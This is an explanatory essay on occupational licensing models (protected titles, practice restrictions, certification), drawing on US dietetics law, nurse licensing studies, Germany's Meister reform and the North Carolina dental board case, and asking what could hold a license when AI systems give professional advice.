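# Protected Titles, Restricted Practices and Certification as Ways to License AI Systems

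## Three ways to regulate who may do skilled work

Occupational regulation is the law on who may offer a skilled service to the public and what they may call themselves. In the United States, most of it comes from the states. The Supreme Court upheld their power to license physicians in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). The number of occupations licensed by at least one state grew from 73 in 1950 to more than 500 about twenty years later, according to figures collected in Berk and van Binsbergen's *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (2019). Legislators usually justify these laws as protection for buyers who cannot tell a competent practitioner from an incompetent one.

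A legislature can use three main tools to promote competent work. Title protection reserves a name, such as "certified dietitian", for people who qualify, but leaves the work open to anyone. A practice restriction reserves the work itself for license holders, whatever they call themselves. Certification is a statement by a public or private body that a provider met a standard, and providers without it may still work. Registration, a weaker tool, requires people to enter their names on a public list but does not test them.

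In 2025 and 2026, legislators, courts and companies began to apply these tools to AI systems that answer medical questions, conduct therapy or give legal advice. They draw on older arguments, most of which concern human workers.

### Dietetics under several kinds of law

American states regulate dietetics, the work of advising people on what to eat, in nearly every way available. The American Nutrition Association's *CNS State-By-State Practice Rights* (2026) tracks where holders of one private credential, the Certified Nutrition Specialist, may work. It covers 53 jurisdictions (the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Guam and Puerto Rico), of which 24 recognize the credential in law. Seven of those 24 protect only a title. Sixteen restrict the practice, a few of them with wide exemptions, and Kentucky restricts it with very broad exceptions. Georgia and Tennessee passed practice restrictions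 as recently as May 2026.

New York protects the titles "certified dietitian" and "certified nutritionist". Under the New York State Education Department's *Article 157*, an applicant for either title normally needs a bachelor's degree in the field, a period of supervised experience and a pass in an examination. (Someone with an associate's degree can qualify through ten years of experience and education and the endorsement of three dietitians.) The certificate only gives its holder the right to use the title. An untrained person may still charge for dietary advice without using either title. The law therefore combines a state-run certificate with a protected title. States commonly do this by examining people and reserving a title for those who pass.

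California, Colorado and Virginia reserve certain titles for people with defined credentials but issue no license or certificate of their own, according to the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *Licensure Map and Statutes by State*. Californians who sell nutrition advice must instead post a notice in letters at least half an inch high, according to the Academy's *California Statutes*. The notice tells customers that state law "allows any person to provide nutritional advice" and that this gives the adviser no authority to treat disease.

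The Florida Statutes' section on *Prohibitions; penalties* (2026) forbids anyone to give nutrition counseling for pay without a license. The next clause reserves the words "dietitian", "nutritionist" and "nutrition counselor" for license holders, so Florida's practice act is also a title act. This combination is normal, and the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* defines a license as regulation that restricts both the title and the practice.

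Heather Kokesch Del Castillo ran the same health-coaching business under both regimes. She started in California, which required no license, and continued, mostly online, after moving to Florida in 2015. She called herself a "holistic health coach" and never a dietitian, so a law that protected only the title would not have applied to her. Florida's law applied because it restricted the practice itself. After a complaint, she paid $500 in fines and $254.09 in investigation costs, then sued on free-speech grounds. A federal appeals court ruled for the state because it saw the act as a professional regulation with "a merely incidental effect on protected speech", according to Justia's summary of *Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022).

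Title laws also raise free-speech problems. Courts have stopped states from reserving the words "interior designer", so the model law from CIDQ (2024), the council that examines interior designers, reserves "registered interior designer" and lets anyone use the shorter title. Some states also authorize title holders to do particular work. ASID's *Alaska Establishes Interior Design Regulation and Independent Practice Rights* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Alaska became the 31st state to regulate interior design, creating a protected title and authorizing its holders to stamp plans for nonstructural interior construction.

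The names of these laws don't reliably show what they do. Alaska, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania all issue a "license" in dietetics that protects only a title. Many states call nursing assistants "certified nurse aides", but the National Governors Association counts the certificate as a license because nobody may do the job in a federally regulated nursing facility without it. Two New York bills show how few words separate the types. One would have replaced "certified" with "licensed" in the state senate's text of the title rule, but the rule would still have protected only a title. Another bill's version of the same section added "practice dietetics and nutrition or" before the word "use", which would turn the law into a practice restriction.

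| State | What the state issues in dietetics | Who may use the title | Who may give paid dietary advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Certificate | Certificate holders | Anyone |
| Pennsylvania | License | License holders | Anyone |
| California | Nothing | People with a defined credential | Anyone, short of treating disease |
| Florida | License | License holders | License holders |

"Registered" is also misleading. A registered dietitian nutritionist holds a private credential that requires an examination, which makes it a certification. Vermont has registration in the strict sense for some psychotherapists. Vermont Statutes' *Roster of Psychotherapists Who Are Nonlicensed and Noncertified* requires anyone who treats mental disorders for pay, and holds none of the state's licenses or certificates in the field, to fill in a form, pay $95 and join a public list. The state does not test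 their competence first, but it holds them accountable in several ways. They must tell each client their qualifications and how to file a complaint, and they may not describe themselves as licensed, State-approved or even "registered". A board can remove them from the roster for misconduct, which includes working beyond their competence without supervision.

A license combines the right to use a title with the right to do the work. *Regulating Health Professionals* (Gaumer, 1984) compares registration, certification and licensure by the source of the information they rest on, the strictness of entry screening and the means of securing compliance. Protecting only a title gives a regulator weak means of securing compliance. A dietitian who loses a New York certificate can no longer use the title but can keep seeing clients, while one who loses a Florida license has to stop charging for the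 work.

A practice restriction has a price that title protection avoids, because somebody must define the work. License holders receive a scope of practice, the list of tasks they may perform and under what supervision, and everyone else has to stay outside it. Doing restricted work without the license is unauthorized practice, even when the person does it well. Nebraska's guidance, which the National Governors Association reproduces, recommends licensure only where four conditions hold:

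- the work could do the public enough harm to justify restricted entry;
- practitioners work independently and nobody can supervise them closely;
- the legislature can define the scope clearly enough to tell it apart from other regulated work;
- the acts in question are not mostly things that ordinary people do anyway.

Advice about food strains the last of these, which may be one reason so many states stop at the title.

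### Buyers who cannot judge quality

The economic case for any of these rules starts with buyers who cannot judge the quality of what is on sale. George Akerlof analyzed this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a defective one). Suppose the quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell which cars are good. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with a quality below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of *p*/2. Buyers value that car at 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody buys a car, even though buyers have the money and would value each car more than its owner does.

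Real markets seldom collapse so completely. In the milder form of the problem, honest or skilled sellers cannot get a price that covers their costs, because buyers will pay only for average quality. When these sellers leave, average quality falls, and the next-best sellers face the same shortfall.

Akerlof thought that institutions arise in markets to counter this. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by not coming back. He also included diplomas and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among these institutions, and he warned that they tend to concentrate power, with bad effects of their own. His argument supports having some remedy, but not licensing in particular.

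Hayne Leland, in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), asked when a minimum standard improves on an unregulated market. He found that it does in a number of cases. The standard removes the worst sellers and the price rises, which in his model draws better sellers in. But he also showed that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. According to the Healthcare Economist blog's summary of his paper, Leland conceded that even where a license is better than no rule, certification would likely be better than a license. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that lemons problems are general and that a minimum standard may or may not help. He concluded that a lemons market does not by itself justify a license.

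In Leland's model, a seller's quality is fixed and the buyer cannot see it. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, looked at sellers who can choose to skimp on quality, and treated a license as a requirement to train. Training makes good work easier, so a trained professional has less to gain from cutting corners. Buyers who care a great deal about quality benefit from the license, while buyers who would have settled for something cheaper lose, since they now pay for training they did not want. The license may raise total welfare if buyers cannot see how much training a seller has. If they can see it, they are able to choose for themselves, and the license makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

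### Friedman's objection and Stigler's

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that if the problem is buyers' ignorance, the solution is to inform them, which a certificate does. Friedman thought the state should not overrule a buyer who knows that only one of two practitioners has passed the test and still prefers the other, perhaps because she is cheaper. He did accept one argument for licensing that informing buyers cannot answer, which is that bad work sometimes hurts people outside the transaction, as when an incompetent physician lets an epidemic spread. But he thought that defenders of licensing rarely relied on this argument, and that most of them really wanted to protect buyers from themselves.

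George Stigler objected in 1971 that regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for ...", a line Mario Pagliero quotes in a review of European licensing. According to this theory, known as capture, those already in a market use regulation to keep competitors out. A license suits this purpose especially well because practicing without one is a crime, whereas a rival without a certificate can still compete by charging less or doing better work.

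Dietetics offers some evidence for Stigler's theory of capture. New York's board, which assists the state on certification and discipline, has at least thirteen members, and ten of them must come from the occupation. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, which represents dietitians, openly lobbies states to enact and strengthen licensure. In some states that have done so, holders of the rival nutrition credential face tight restrictions. They cannot get a license in Mississippi or Missouri and may not treat disease through diet there. In Alabama and South Dakota they may not counsel anyone, according to the American Nutrition Association, which represents the excluded side. None of this proves capture, because dietitians who sincerely worried about patients would lobby for the same laws. It does show that the same people tend to decide both who is competent and who gets the business.

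Berk and van Binsbergen go further than Friedman and doubt that even certification helps buyers. In their model, the number of skilled people is fixed and the market also contains charlatans, who sell a service they know they cannot deliver. Buyers already pay less because they might hire a charlatan. If the government tells everyone who the charlatans are, the price rises to match the better expected quality, which would leave buyers as well off as before, and then rises further because there are fewer competitors. Total welfare increases because skilled people now serve the buyers who value them most, but sellers gain more than the total increase, so buyers end up worse off. Licensing does worse in their account because it also shuts out some skilled people who fail the test.

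Leland assumed that a higher price brings in more good work. Berk and van Binsbergen disagreed with him because they had in mind professions where talent is too scarce for that to happen. Software that its owner can copy looks closer to Leland's case, at least until computing capacity runs short.

### A market with two providers

A small example shows how a protected title differs from a practice restriction. There are two providers, one good and one poor, and enough buyers for both. A good job is worth 120 to a buyer and costs the provider 85. A poor job is worth 40 and costs 20. The surplus from a job is its worth minus its cost, whatever price the buyer and provider agree on, so the good job creates a surplus of 35 and the poor one 20.

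With no rule, buyers cannot tell the providers apart, so they will pay at most the average worth of a job, (120 + 40) / 2 = 80. The good provider needs at least 85, so it leaves the market. Buyers then know that only poor work remains and pay between 20 and 40 for it. The market produces a surplus of 20.

If the state reserves a title for the good provider, buyers who see the title will pay up to 120, so the good provider stays. Other buyers can still hire the poor provider at 40 or less. Both jobs happen, and the surplus is 35 + 20 = 55. A practice restriction also brings the good provider back but bans the poor one, which leaves a surplus of 35. As Friedman argued, the title does better, in this case by the 20 in surplus from the poor provider's job.

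Next, suppose each poor job also harms a third party by 30. The buyer ignores this harm because someone else bears it, so everyone behaves as before and only the totals change.

| Rule | Who works | Surplus | Surplus if each poor job harms a third party by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Poor provider only | 20 | −10 |
| Title protection | Both | 55 | 25 |
| Practice restriction | Good provider only | 35 | 35 |

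The order of title and restriction reverses. A restriction does better than a title once the harm exceeds 20, the amount that the poor job was worth to the people who agreed on it. A third option is to keep the title and make the poor provider pay for the damage. His cost per job becomes 50, but informed buyers offer no more than 40, so he chooses to quit. The surplus is then 35, the same as under the restriction. This works only if the victim can find him and he has the money to pay.

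The figures assume that the test is accurate and costs nothing, that buyers notice and understand the title, and that buyers learn nothing from reviews or their own experience. These assumptions favor regulation. If the test passed both providers, the title and the license would carry no information, and the results would be the same as with no rule. If buyers didn't notice or understand the title, protecting it would change nothing, whereas a practice restriction works even for buyers who have never heard of it. In many trades, reviews and experience would give buyers some of the information the test provides.

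The example also assumes that whoever sets the standard wants only to separate good work from poor. If the profession sets it instead, as Leland feared, it might demand training that adds 30 to the cost of the good job without improving it. The good job would then cost 115 and yield 5. Under a practice restriction, the market would produce only that 5, which is worse than the 20 it produces with no rule. Under title protection, the total would be 25, because people who want something cheap could still hire the poor provider. A bad standard does much less damage when people may ignore it. Once the third-party harm is included again, the total is −5 under title protection and 5 under the restriction, so a serious enough danger to outsiders can justify even a badly designed license.

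The size of these effects in practice has to be measured. In a 1984 review of the health professions, Gaumer wrote that nobody yet knew how licensing compared with certification.

### What could hold an AI license

All of these statutes take for granted that the practitioner is a human being. New York's applicants must be at least eighteen and have a degree. When the worker is an AI system, a legislature has to decide who or what would hold the license before it can decide what the license should require. There are at least five candidates:

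- The model, meaning the trained system that a developer builds and that many other companies may then put into their own products. One examination would have to cover everything those companies do with it.
- The deployed product, meaning a model together with its instructions, its tools and its limits, which a company offers for one purpose such as renewing prescriptions. This is the thing that the buyer actually deals with, and it can change with every update.
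- The company that offers the product, or deployer (sometimes the same firm as the developer). It can carry insurance, pay a fine and lose the right to trade. A regulator would mostly be judging its procedures.
- The supervising professional, a doctor or lawyer who already has a license and answers for the system's work as for an assistant's. Existing boards could discipline this person under the powers they have now.
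- The engineer who designs the system or approves its release, and who would sign for it much as Alaska's interior designers stamp a plan.

Who must hold a license, if anyone, may depend on which of the three methods a state uses. A certifier can vouch for an AI product without anyone having to accept that the product is a practitioner. A title law needs no license holder if the legislature forbids a chatbot to call itself a doctor and provides no way for it to qualify. A practice restriction needs someone who can hold the license and lose it. That is harder to arrange for an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, than for a tool that a professional uses and checks. A state can also license more than one party. In a hospital, for example, the operator and the doctors hold separate licenses, and a federal agency approves the drugs.

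## American nurses and German craftsmen: two switches between title and license

Occupations that moved between a protected title and a license are better evidence about the two models than a comparison of New York's dietitians with Florida's, because the two states differ in many other ways. Between 1939 and 1980, nearly every American state turned a voluntary certificate for registered nurses into a compulsory license. Germany moved the other way in 2004, when it let people run a business in 53 trades without a master craftsman's qualification. In 2020 it brought the requirement back for 12 trades.

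### How the states came to license nurses

American nursing has had two branches since the late 1800s. Registered nurses have more training, and practical nurses often work under their supervision. States first regulated both with a voluntary certificate, which most states had for registered nurses by about 1950 and for practical nurses by about 1960. They later made a license compulsory.

*What Are the Long Run Effects of Nurse Occupational Licensure?* (Law and Marks, 2014) dates the first compulsory nursing license to California in 1939, followed by Arkansas and Montana in 1947. By 1980 only Georgia, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia did not require registered nurses to be licensed. States were slower to require licenses for practical nurses, and thirteen, including California, still did not in 1982.

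The dates are somewhat uncertain. Law and Marks list 30 states that licensed registered nurses by 1962. By another count, only eight states had mandatory laws that year, though nursing boards in sixteen more claimed theirs were mandatory. Errors in the dates would usually make the effect of a license look smaller than it was.

The states switched at different times, so the late ones can serve as a comparison for the early ones, a method called difference-in-differences. Law and Marks's averages for registered nurses show how it works. The early states are those that switched before 1958, and pay is in 2014 dollars.

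| States | Average pay, 1950 | Average pay, 1980 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed early | $18,843 | $35,872 | +$17,029 |
| Licensed late | $18,918 | $34,171 | +$15,253 |

Nurses' pay rose by about $1,800 more in the states that licensed early than in those that licensed late. The early states had licensed nurses 19 years sooner on average, so the gap was a little over $90 for each extra year of licensing. Registered nurses' share of the labor force grew by nearly the same amount in both groups, 0.57 percentage points in the early states and 0.54 in the late ones.

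A comparison like this measures the effect of the license only if both groups of states would otherwise have followed the same path. Reassuringly, Law and Marks found almost no correlation between nurses' pay in 1950 and the year in which a state licensed them. But the number of nurses was correlated with the licensing year. States with relatively many registered nurses tended to license them early, while states with relatively many practical nurses tended to license them late.

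### Three estimates of the effect on nurses

Law and Marks studied this question several times and did not always get the same answer. In an early version, they used the censuses of 1950 to 1970 to compare states that switched with states that did not, and found that the switch had little or no effect on wages or on the number of people working as nurses.

The 2014 draft added the 1980 census and measured how many years a license had been in force, not just whether a state had one. It also allowed for each nurse's age, education, hours and family. With these adjustments, a registered nurse's annual pay rose by about $100 for every year of licensing. The estimate fell to $64 when education, hours and some other factors were left out, and the estimates for practical nurses were around $20. All of these lower estimates could have been due to chance. Even the highest estimate adds up to only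 $1,000 over a decade, while registered nurses' pay grew by more than $6,400 in the 1950s for other reasons.

In the published version, *The Labor-Market Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws in Nursing* (2017), Law and Marks estimated that licensing raised wages by 5 to 10 percent and again found no evidence that it reduced the number of nurses.

Part of the difference probably arises because licensing laws normally let existing nurses keep working, so for some years after a switch most nurses in a state had entered under the old rules. In a study that ends in 1970, many states are still in this early phase. The results are also sensitive to the choice of controls, as the drop from $100 to $64 shows. But the last two estimates are closer than they look, because ten years at $100 a year come to about 5 percent of a registered nurse's average pay in 1950 and 3 percent in 1980.

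In all three versions, the number of nurses did not fall. That counts against the theory of capture, which predicts higher pay and fewer practitioners. It also gives little support to the rival theory, in which a license reassures buyers and so raises both pay and the number of practitioners. Law and Marks accept that the two effects may have canceled each other out, or that neither theory is right. Hospitals may also have preferred certified nurses already, in which case the law mostly confirmed existing practice. The census would also have counted some people whom the law shut out, because it recorded anyone who claimed to be a nurse as one.

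In the 2014 draft, Law and Marks favored the theory that licenses reassure buyers, partly because non-white registered nurses gained in pay and numbers where licensing had been in place longer. They reasoned that a license helps most those whose skill employers would otherwise doubt. The gain in pay remained in the 2017 version, but the estimated effect on the number of non-white nurses turned negative and was too small to distinguish from chance, which leaves the theory with little support.

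None of the three versions measures the quality of care. Higher pay might mean that patients got better nurses or that hospitals paid more for the same ones, and one cannot tell which from wage data.

### What Germany changed in 2004

A German craftsman normally starts with an apprenticeship of two or three years, which makes him a *Geselle*, or journeyman. To become a *Meister* (master craftsman), he must pass a four-part examination in practical skill, the theory of his trade, business and law, and the teaching of apprentices. Full-time preparatory courses take one to three years. They cost between €4,000 and €10,000 in 2010, according to Rostam-Afschar (2015), *Regulatory Effects of the Amendment to the HwO in 2004*, a study for the European Commission. (The HwO is the *Handwerksordnung*, the German crafts code.) The qualification lasts for life, with no retesting when techniques change.

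Until 2004, only a Meister could normally run a business in any of 94 trades. Employees did not need the title, although they did much of the work and often took responsibility for its quality. The rule relied on the Meister to make sure they worked properly. An AI license held by a supervising professional would work similarly.

Germany had previously let craftsmen run a business without a Meister certificate. The German Reich introduced freedom of trade in 1871, and from 1908 it required the certificate only for training apprentices. The requirement for running a business came back in 1935. The American occupation zone dropped it after the war, and West Germany restored it in 1953.

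The government announced its reform in March 2003 and put it into force on January 1, 2004. It treated the 94 trades in three ways:

- In 53 trades, including tiling, interior decoration and building cleaning, anyone could now open a business.
- In 35 trades, including roofing and plumbing, a journeyman could open one after six years of experience, four of them in a position of responsibility.
- In the last 6, including chimney sweeping and the fitting of hearing aids, the old requirement stayed.

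People in the 53 freed trades could still take the examination and call themselves Meister. They were in much the same position as New York's dietitians.

The legislature chose which 53 trades to free based on danger to the public and how many apprentices each trade trained, and it tended to free trades that trained few. Workers in the freed trades also had lower qualifications on average. Simply comparing freed and regulated trades would therefore be misleading, so the better evaluations compare how each group changed.

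### More businesses, and uncertain effects on pay

The number of businesses in the freed trades more than doubled in five years, according to the crafts confederation's figures, which Rostam-Afschar reproduces. The figures also include a third group, trades similar to crafts that had never needed a Meister.

| Trades | Businesses, end of 2003 | End of 2004 | End of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed in 2004 | 74,940 | 102,568 | 175,557 |
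| Still regulated | 587,762 | 595,309 | 602,605 |
| Never regulated | 183,886 | 189,216 | 188,526 |

Many of the new businesses were tiny. The official crafts census leaves out any business with revenue below €17,500. In 2008 it counted 91,598 businesses in the freed trades, about half the number on the confederation's list, compared with about four-fifths in the regulated trades.

Surveys of workers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The self-employed share in the freed trades rose from 7.5 percent in 2003 to 9.8 percent in 2008, while in the six trades that kept the full requirement it fell from 19.7 to 19.3 percent. Using difference-in-differences, Rostam-Afschar estimates a relative increase of more than 40 percent in the chance that someone in a freed trade was self-employed.

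Self-employment in the crafts rose just as much in 2004 among German citizens and among people who received no start-up subsidy. So neither the European Union's admission of new members that year nor Germany's subsidies for unemployed people who started businesses seems to explain the jump. The admission of Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 probably added to the later growth.

Bizer, Haverkamp and Proeger (2019), in *Stellungnahme zur Wiedereinführung der Meisterpflicht im Handwerk*, reviewed the evaluations for the economics ministry and the federal parliament. They report that the reform especially helped people with few qualifications, immigrants and women to start businesses. Growth was strongest among tilers, floor layers, interior decorators and photographers, while some other deregulated trades hardly changed.

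Businesses founded after the reform were less likely to last. In the freed trades, 69 percent of businesses founded in 2001 survived for five years, compared with 46 percent of those founded in 2007. The financial crisis may account for part of the drop. Rostam-Afschar found no significant rise in closures, but he relied on survey questions that people could decline to answer, and the chambers' registers show more closures after the reform.

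If the Meister rule had protected owners from competition, and if they had shared the proceeds with their staff, the staff's pay should have fallen after 2004. The evidence for this is mixed:

- Rostam-Afschar saw no effect on average pay in a panel of businesses.
- MZES's *Occupational Licensing*, a summary of research at a social science center in Mannheim, reports no effect on average wages or employment in social security records.
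- Lergetporer, Ruhose and Simon (2018), in *Entry Barriers and the Labor Market Outcomes of Incumbent Workers*, also used social security records but matched existing workers in freed trades with similar workers elsewhere. Bizer and colleagues count theirs among the studies that found small losses for employees.
- Fredriksen (2020), in *Does occupational licensing impact incomes?*, turned to the self-employed. Bizer and colleagues, citing an earlier version of her work, report no detectable effect on their incomes.

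It seems most likely that employees had small losses and owners had none, which is odd because owners faced the new competition directly. Owners may have avoided losses because the new businesses mostly took small jobs that the established ones did not want.

Revenue per worker and investment did not visibly change either. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the panel covers only businesses with at least one employee in the social security system and so leaves out the one-person businesses that made up most of the growth.

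Less is known about the reform's effect on prices. Supporters expected competition to make craft work cheaper, but Germany has no price index for individual trades, so nobody has established whether it did.

### Customers' ratings of Meister businesses

Opponents of the reform feared that it would lower the quality of work. No study has compared quality before and after 2004, but one has compared businesses with and without a Meister since then. Fredriksen, Runst and Bizer (2016), in *Masterful Meisters?*, used records from MyHammer, a website where households post jobs, craftsmen compete for them and customers rate the result. The data covered every contract that a business signed with the site between May 2013 and October 2015. Excluding trades that clearly still required a Meister left 5,144 businesses and about 35,000 ratings.

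Meister businesses did slightly better. They had a 93 percent chance of the top overall rating, compared with 91 percent for the others, after allowing for size, legal form, age, region and type of work. For the top quality rating, the figures were 83 and 80 percent. Having a Meister was associated with average ratings 0.04 to 0.08 points higher, on scales that run to 3 or 5. Meister businesses also stayed on the site longer, by about 256 days at the median.

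There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Customers gave the top overall rating 92 percent of the time, which makes differences hard to detect. Businesses that expect bad ratings may never join the site, and those that get them tend to leave. Fredriksen and colleagues tried to allow for this with other statistical models and got similar results, but they had no data on the businesses that never joined. Customers could also see who had the title, which may have influenced their ratings. The sample also includes painting and varnishing, a trade that stayed on the regulated list.

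A rating also covers only what a customer can notice soon after the job. Lankau and Müller (2017), in *Vor- und Nachteile des Meisterbriefs im Vergleich zu freiwilligen Qualifikationszertifikaten*, give the example of mold that may take years to appear after someone fits insulation badly. Hidden faults like this are a large part of the case for regulating builders.

Even a perfect rating would not explain any difference in quality between craftsmen with the Meister title and those without it. The Meister courses may make people better at their work, or better craftsmen may be more willing to take them. The title is useful to a customer choosing between two tilers in either case. But a legislature deciding whether to require the courses needs to know which explanation is right, because compulsory training does little good if it only identifies people who were already skilled.

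Both sides have cited the same ratings. Fredriksen and colleagues concluded that the ratings should ease fears about consumer protection under a voluntary title. Lankau and Müller, from the same institute in Göttingen, cited them as a sign that average quality in the freed trades had very probably fallen. But the ratings all date from after the reform, so they can't show that quality fell. They support the narrower conclusion that customers could still learn a little about quality from the voluntary title.

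### Fewer apprentices after 2009

The reform's best-documented harm was to apprenticeship training, not to the work that customers bought. Runst and Thomä (2018), in *Does occupational deregulation affect in-company vocational training?*, studied apprenticeships across the crafts sector from 1997 to 2016. Apprentice numbers fell in both regulated and deregulated trades, partly because more young Germans were going to university. The average regulated trade had 32 percent fewer apprentices in 2009–2016 than in 1998–2003, while the average deregulated trade had 40 percent fewer.

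Runst and Thomä compared the two groups of trades year by year and found no significant difference in trend through 2008. From 2009 on, training in the freed trades dropped by a further 13 to 30 percent, depending on the measure and the controls. They checked this against an artificial comparison trade, a weighted mix of regulated trades whose numbers had closely tracked those of the freed trades before 2004. The gap again opened mainly in 2009.

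They considered three explanations. Many of the new businesses had only one person, who seldom has the capacity to train anyone. Employers may also have become less willing to train journeymen who could now leave and immediately compete with them. Both effects should have begun in 2004.

The third explanation fits the delay. German law requires anyone who trains apprentices to show that he can teach, and the Meister examination includes a part on teaching. An owner in a regulated trade is therefore already qualified to train when he opens his business. An owner without a Meister has to take a separate examination, which takes time and money. Germany suspended this examination between 2003 and 2009, and the deregulated trades fell behind when it returned.

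A recession also struck in 2009, but Runst and Thomä's result held when they accounted for the trades that depended on exporting industries. The timing is good evidence for the third explanation, though it doesn't rule out a gradual effect from the growth of tiny businesses.

Rostam-Afschar had already called the training argument a red herring. He argued that the Meister rule existed to protect consumers, and that a government that wants more apprentices can subsidize them directly. He has a point, since the link between running a business and training apprentices was an accident of how Germany had designed its examination. But the loss was real, and there was no obvious cheaper way to avoid it. The government ended the suspension because it had produced fewer new training places than expected and seemed to have harmed training quality.

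Bizer and colleagues report that the number of people passing the Meister examination also fell after the reform, by more than half in the freed trades but only slightly in the regulated ones. Among business owners in the freed trades in 2017, 74 percent of those who had founded their business before the reform had the title, compared with 26 percent of those who had founded theirs since.

### The partial return in 2020

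By 2019 the governing coalition had a working group on the Meister certificate, and three opposition parties, the AfD, the FDP and Die Linke, had introduced their own motions. The Bundestag's economic committee held a hearing that June, for which ifh Göttingen submitted its *Stellungnahme des Volkswirtschaftlichen Instituts für Mittelstand und Handwerk an der Universität Göttingen* (2019) as evidence.

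Trade associations wanted the requirement back. They blamed its abolition for poorer work, failing businesses and a shortage of trained apprentices, according to *You Better Be a "Meister" If You Want to Start a Business*, an article in the American art magazine Hyperallergic. Critics answered that the requirement would stifle competition and make it harder for workers to move up. The European Commission had been pressing EU members for years to loosen such rules, and two German advisory bodies, the Deregulation Commission and the Monopolies Commission, had criticized the Meister rule in the 1990s.

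Bizer and colleagues sided with the associations, but for a different reason. They conceded that the reform's effects on prices and quality were unknown. However, they thought the loss of training and qualifications would weaken Germany's capacity to innovate, and they gave this more weight than the benefits of competition, without quantifying either. Kilian Bizer had also co-written the study of customer ratings, which found that a voluntary title works reasonably well for consumers. That finding is compatible with his support for the associations, because it concerns information for buyers rather than the supply of skilled people.

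The trade associations represent existing businesses, which gain when fewer newcomers can enter. The Göttingen institute belongs to the Deutsches Handwerksinstitut, whose *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2025) appears on the crafts confederation's website. On the other side, Rostam-Afschar's skeptical study received funding from the European Commission. These ties are a better reason to be wary of the recommendations than to reject the findings. The drop in training, for example, appears under two different methods in records of the entire sector, but to get from findings to a recommendation, each side had to decide how much training or competition is worth.

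The law restored the requirement for twelve trades. Its stated aims included protecting life and health and preserving cultural heritage, according to Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung 4.Gesetz zur Änderung der HwO (4. HwO-Novelle)* (2025), an entry in the federal register of lobbyists. The association of wood turners and wooden toy makers, whose trade is one of the twelve, filed the entry and is lobbying with the crafts confederation over the law's official evaluation. Toy making was presumably included more to preserve heritage than to protect life and health. Foreign craftsmen can avoid the requirement if they prove at least five years of experience, Hyperallergic reports.

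Bizer and colleagues had warned that newcomers might avoid the new rule. Interior decorators do some of the same work as painters, and the work of tilers and parquet layers overlaps with that of floor layers, who have never needed a Meister. A newcomer can register under whichever trade has the lightest rules. Restoring the requirement in one trade may therefore achieve little unless the legislature also regulates the trades that overlap with it.

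Runst and Thomä (2024), in *Deregulierung, Re-Regulierung*, found early signs that the new law is undoing the effects of 2004, but left open whether those signs would hold up. The Thünen Institute's *The impact of regulation in the German crafts sector, a first look*, a note on the same research, also calls the results preliminary. One difficulty is that the new entry rule and the first Covid lockdown both reached the crafts in spring 2020, as Haverkamp, Runst and Proeger (2021) point out in *Das Handwerk zwischen Corona-Krise und Rückvermeisterung*. Either could have caused a drop in new businesses that year.

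### What happens when one model replaces the other

Dropping a license takes effect much faster than imposing one. In Germany, the number of businesses in the trades that no longer required a license rose by 37 percent in the first year. A new license usually exempts everyone already at work, so it changes an occupation only as new workers replace those who retire. Law and Marks needed three decades of census data to find a modest effect on nurses' pay. A government that imposes a license after something has gone wrong should not expect it to improve the existing workforce soon, unless it also tests current workers.

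The German reform had a large effect on entry, while the American one had no visible effect on the number of nurses. This may be partly because their customers differ. Many nurses work for hospitals, which hire repeatedly and can check a certificate themselves, so requiring a license may have changed little. Tilers sell to households that rarely buy their services, and many of these households were evidently willing to hire someone without a title. If this explanation is right, switching from title to license matters most, and removes the most choice, where the buyers are not experts.

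Germany's experience also complicates Friedman's case for certificates. A voluntary certificate informs buyers only about the people who get one, and after 2004 most new owners in the deregulated trades did not. Lankau and Müller expect such a market to split into a more expensive part with qualified craftsmen and a cheaper part where nobody has much reason to train. They would accept this only in trades that pose no danger to customers. In parquet laying, the lower quality may be acceptable because households on a small budget get a floor they could not otherwise afford.

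The fall in apprenticeships is the effect a legislature would be most likely to overlook. Suppose Germany had inspected thousands of tiled bathrooms in 2003 and again in 2010 and found them equally good. The reform would have passed this test, even though the deregulated trades were by then training fewer of the people who would tile bathrooms in 2030. A test that compared an AI system's work with a professional's could likewise show that the system does the job just as well, but it would not count the juniors the professional would have trained.

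## The North Carolina dental board and the measured effects of licensing

The theory of capture has more support in dentistry than in nursing, where it found little. North Carolina's dental licensing board drove its members' cheaper competitors out of business and later had to defend itself before the Supreme Court.

North Carolina dentists began whitening teeth in the 1990s and earned substantial fees for it. By 2003, non-dentists were charging less for the same service, some of them at kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, which licenses them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), most of the complaints were mainly about the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers.

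State law reserved six of the board's eight seats for practicing dentists, whom other dentists elected. Hygienists elected the seventh member, and the governor appointed the eighth to represent consumers. No public official could remove an elected member. Eight of the ten people who sat on the board during the dispute had earned fees from whitening. The board put a dentist in charge of its investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. The board's chief operations officer said it was "going forth to do battle" with the non-dentists.

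Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead to whitening businesses and to the companies that made their products. Many told the recipient to stop practicing dentistry, warned that doing so without a license is a crime, and said or strongly implied that whitening teeth is dentistry. In 2007, the board persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists against offering the service. The dental board also wrote to mall operators, suggesting that they consider expelling the kiosks. Non-dentists then stopped whitening teeth in North Carolina.

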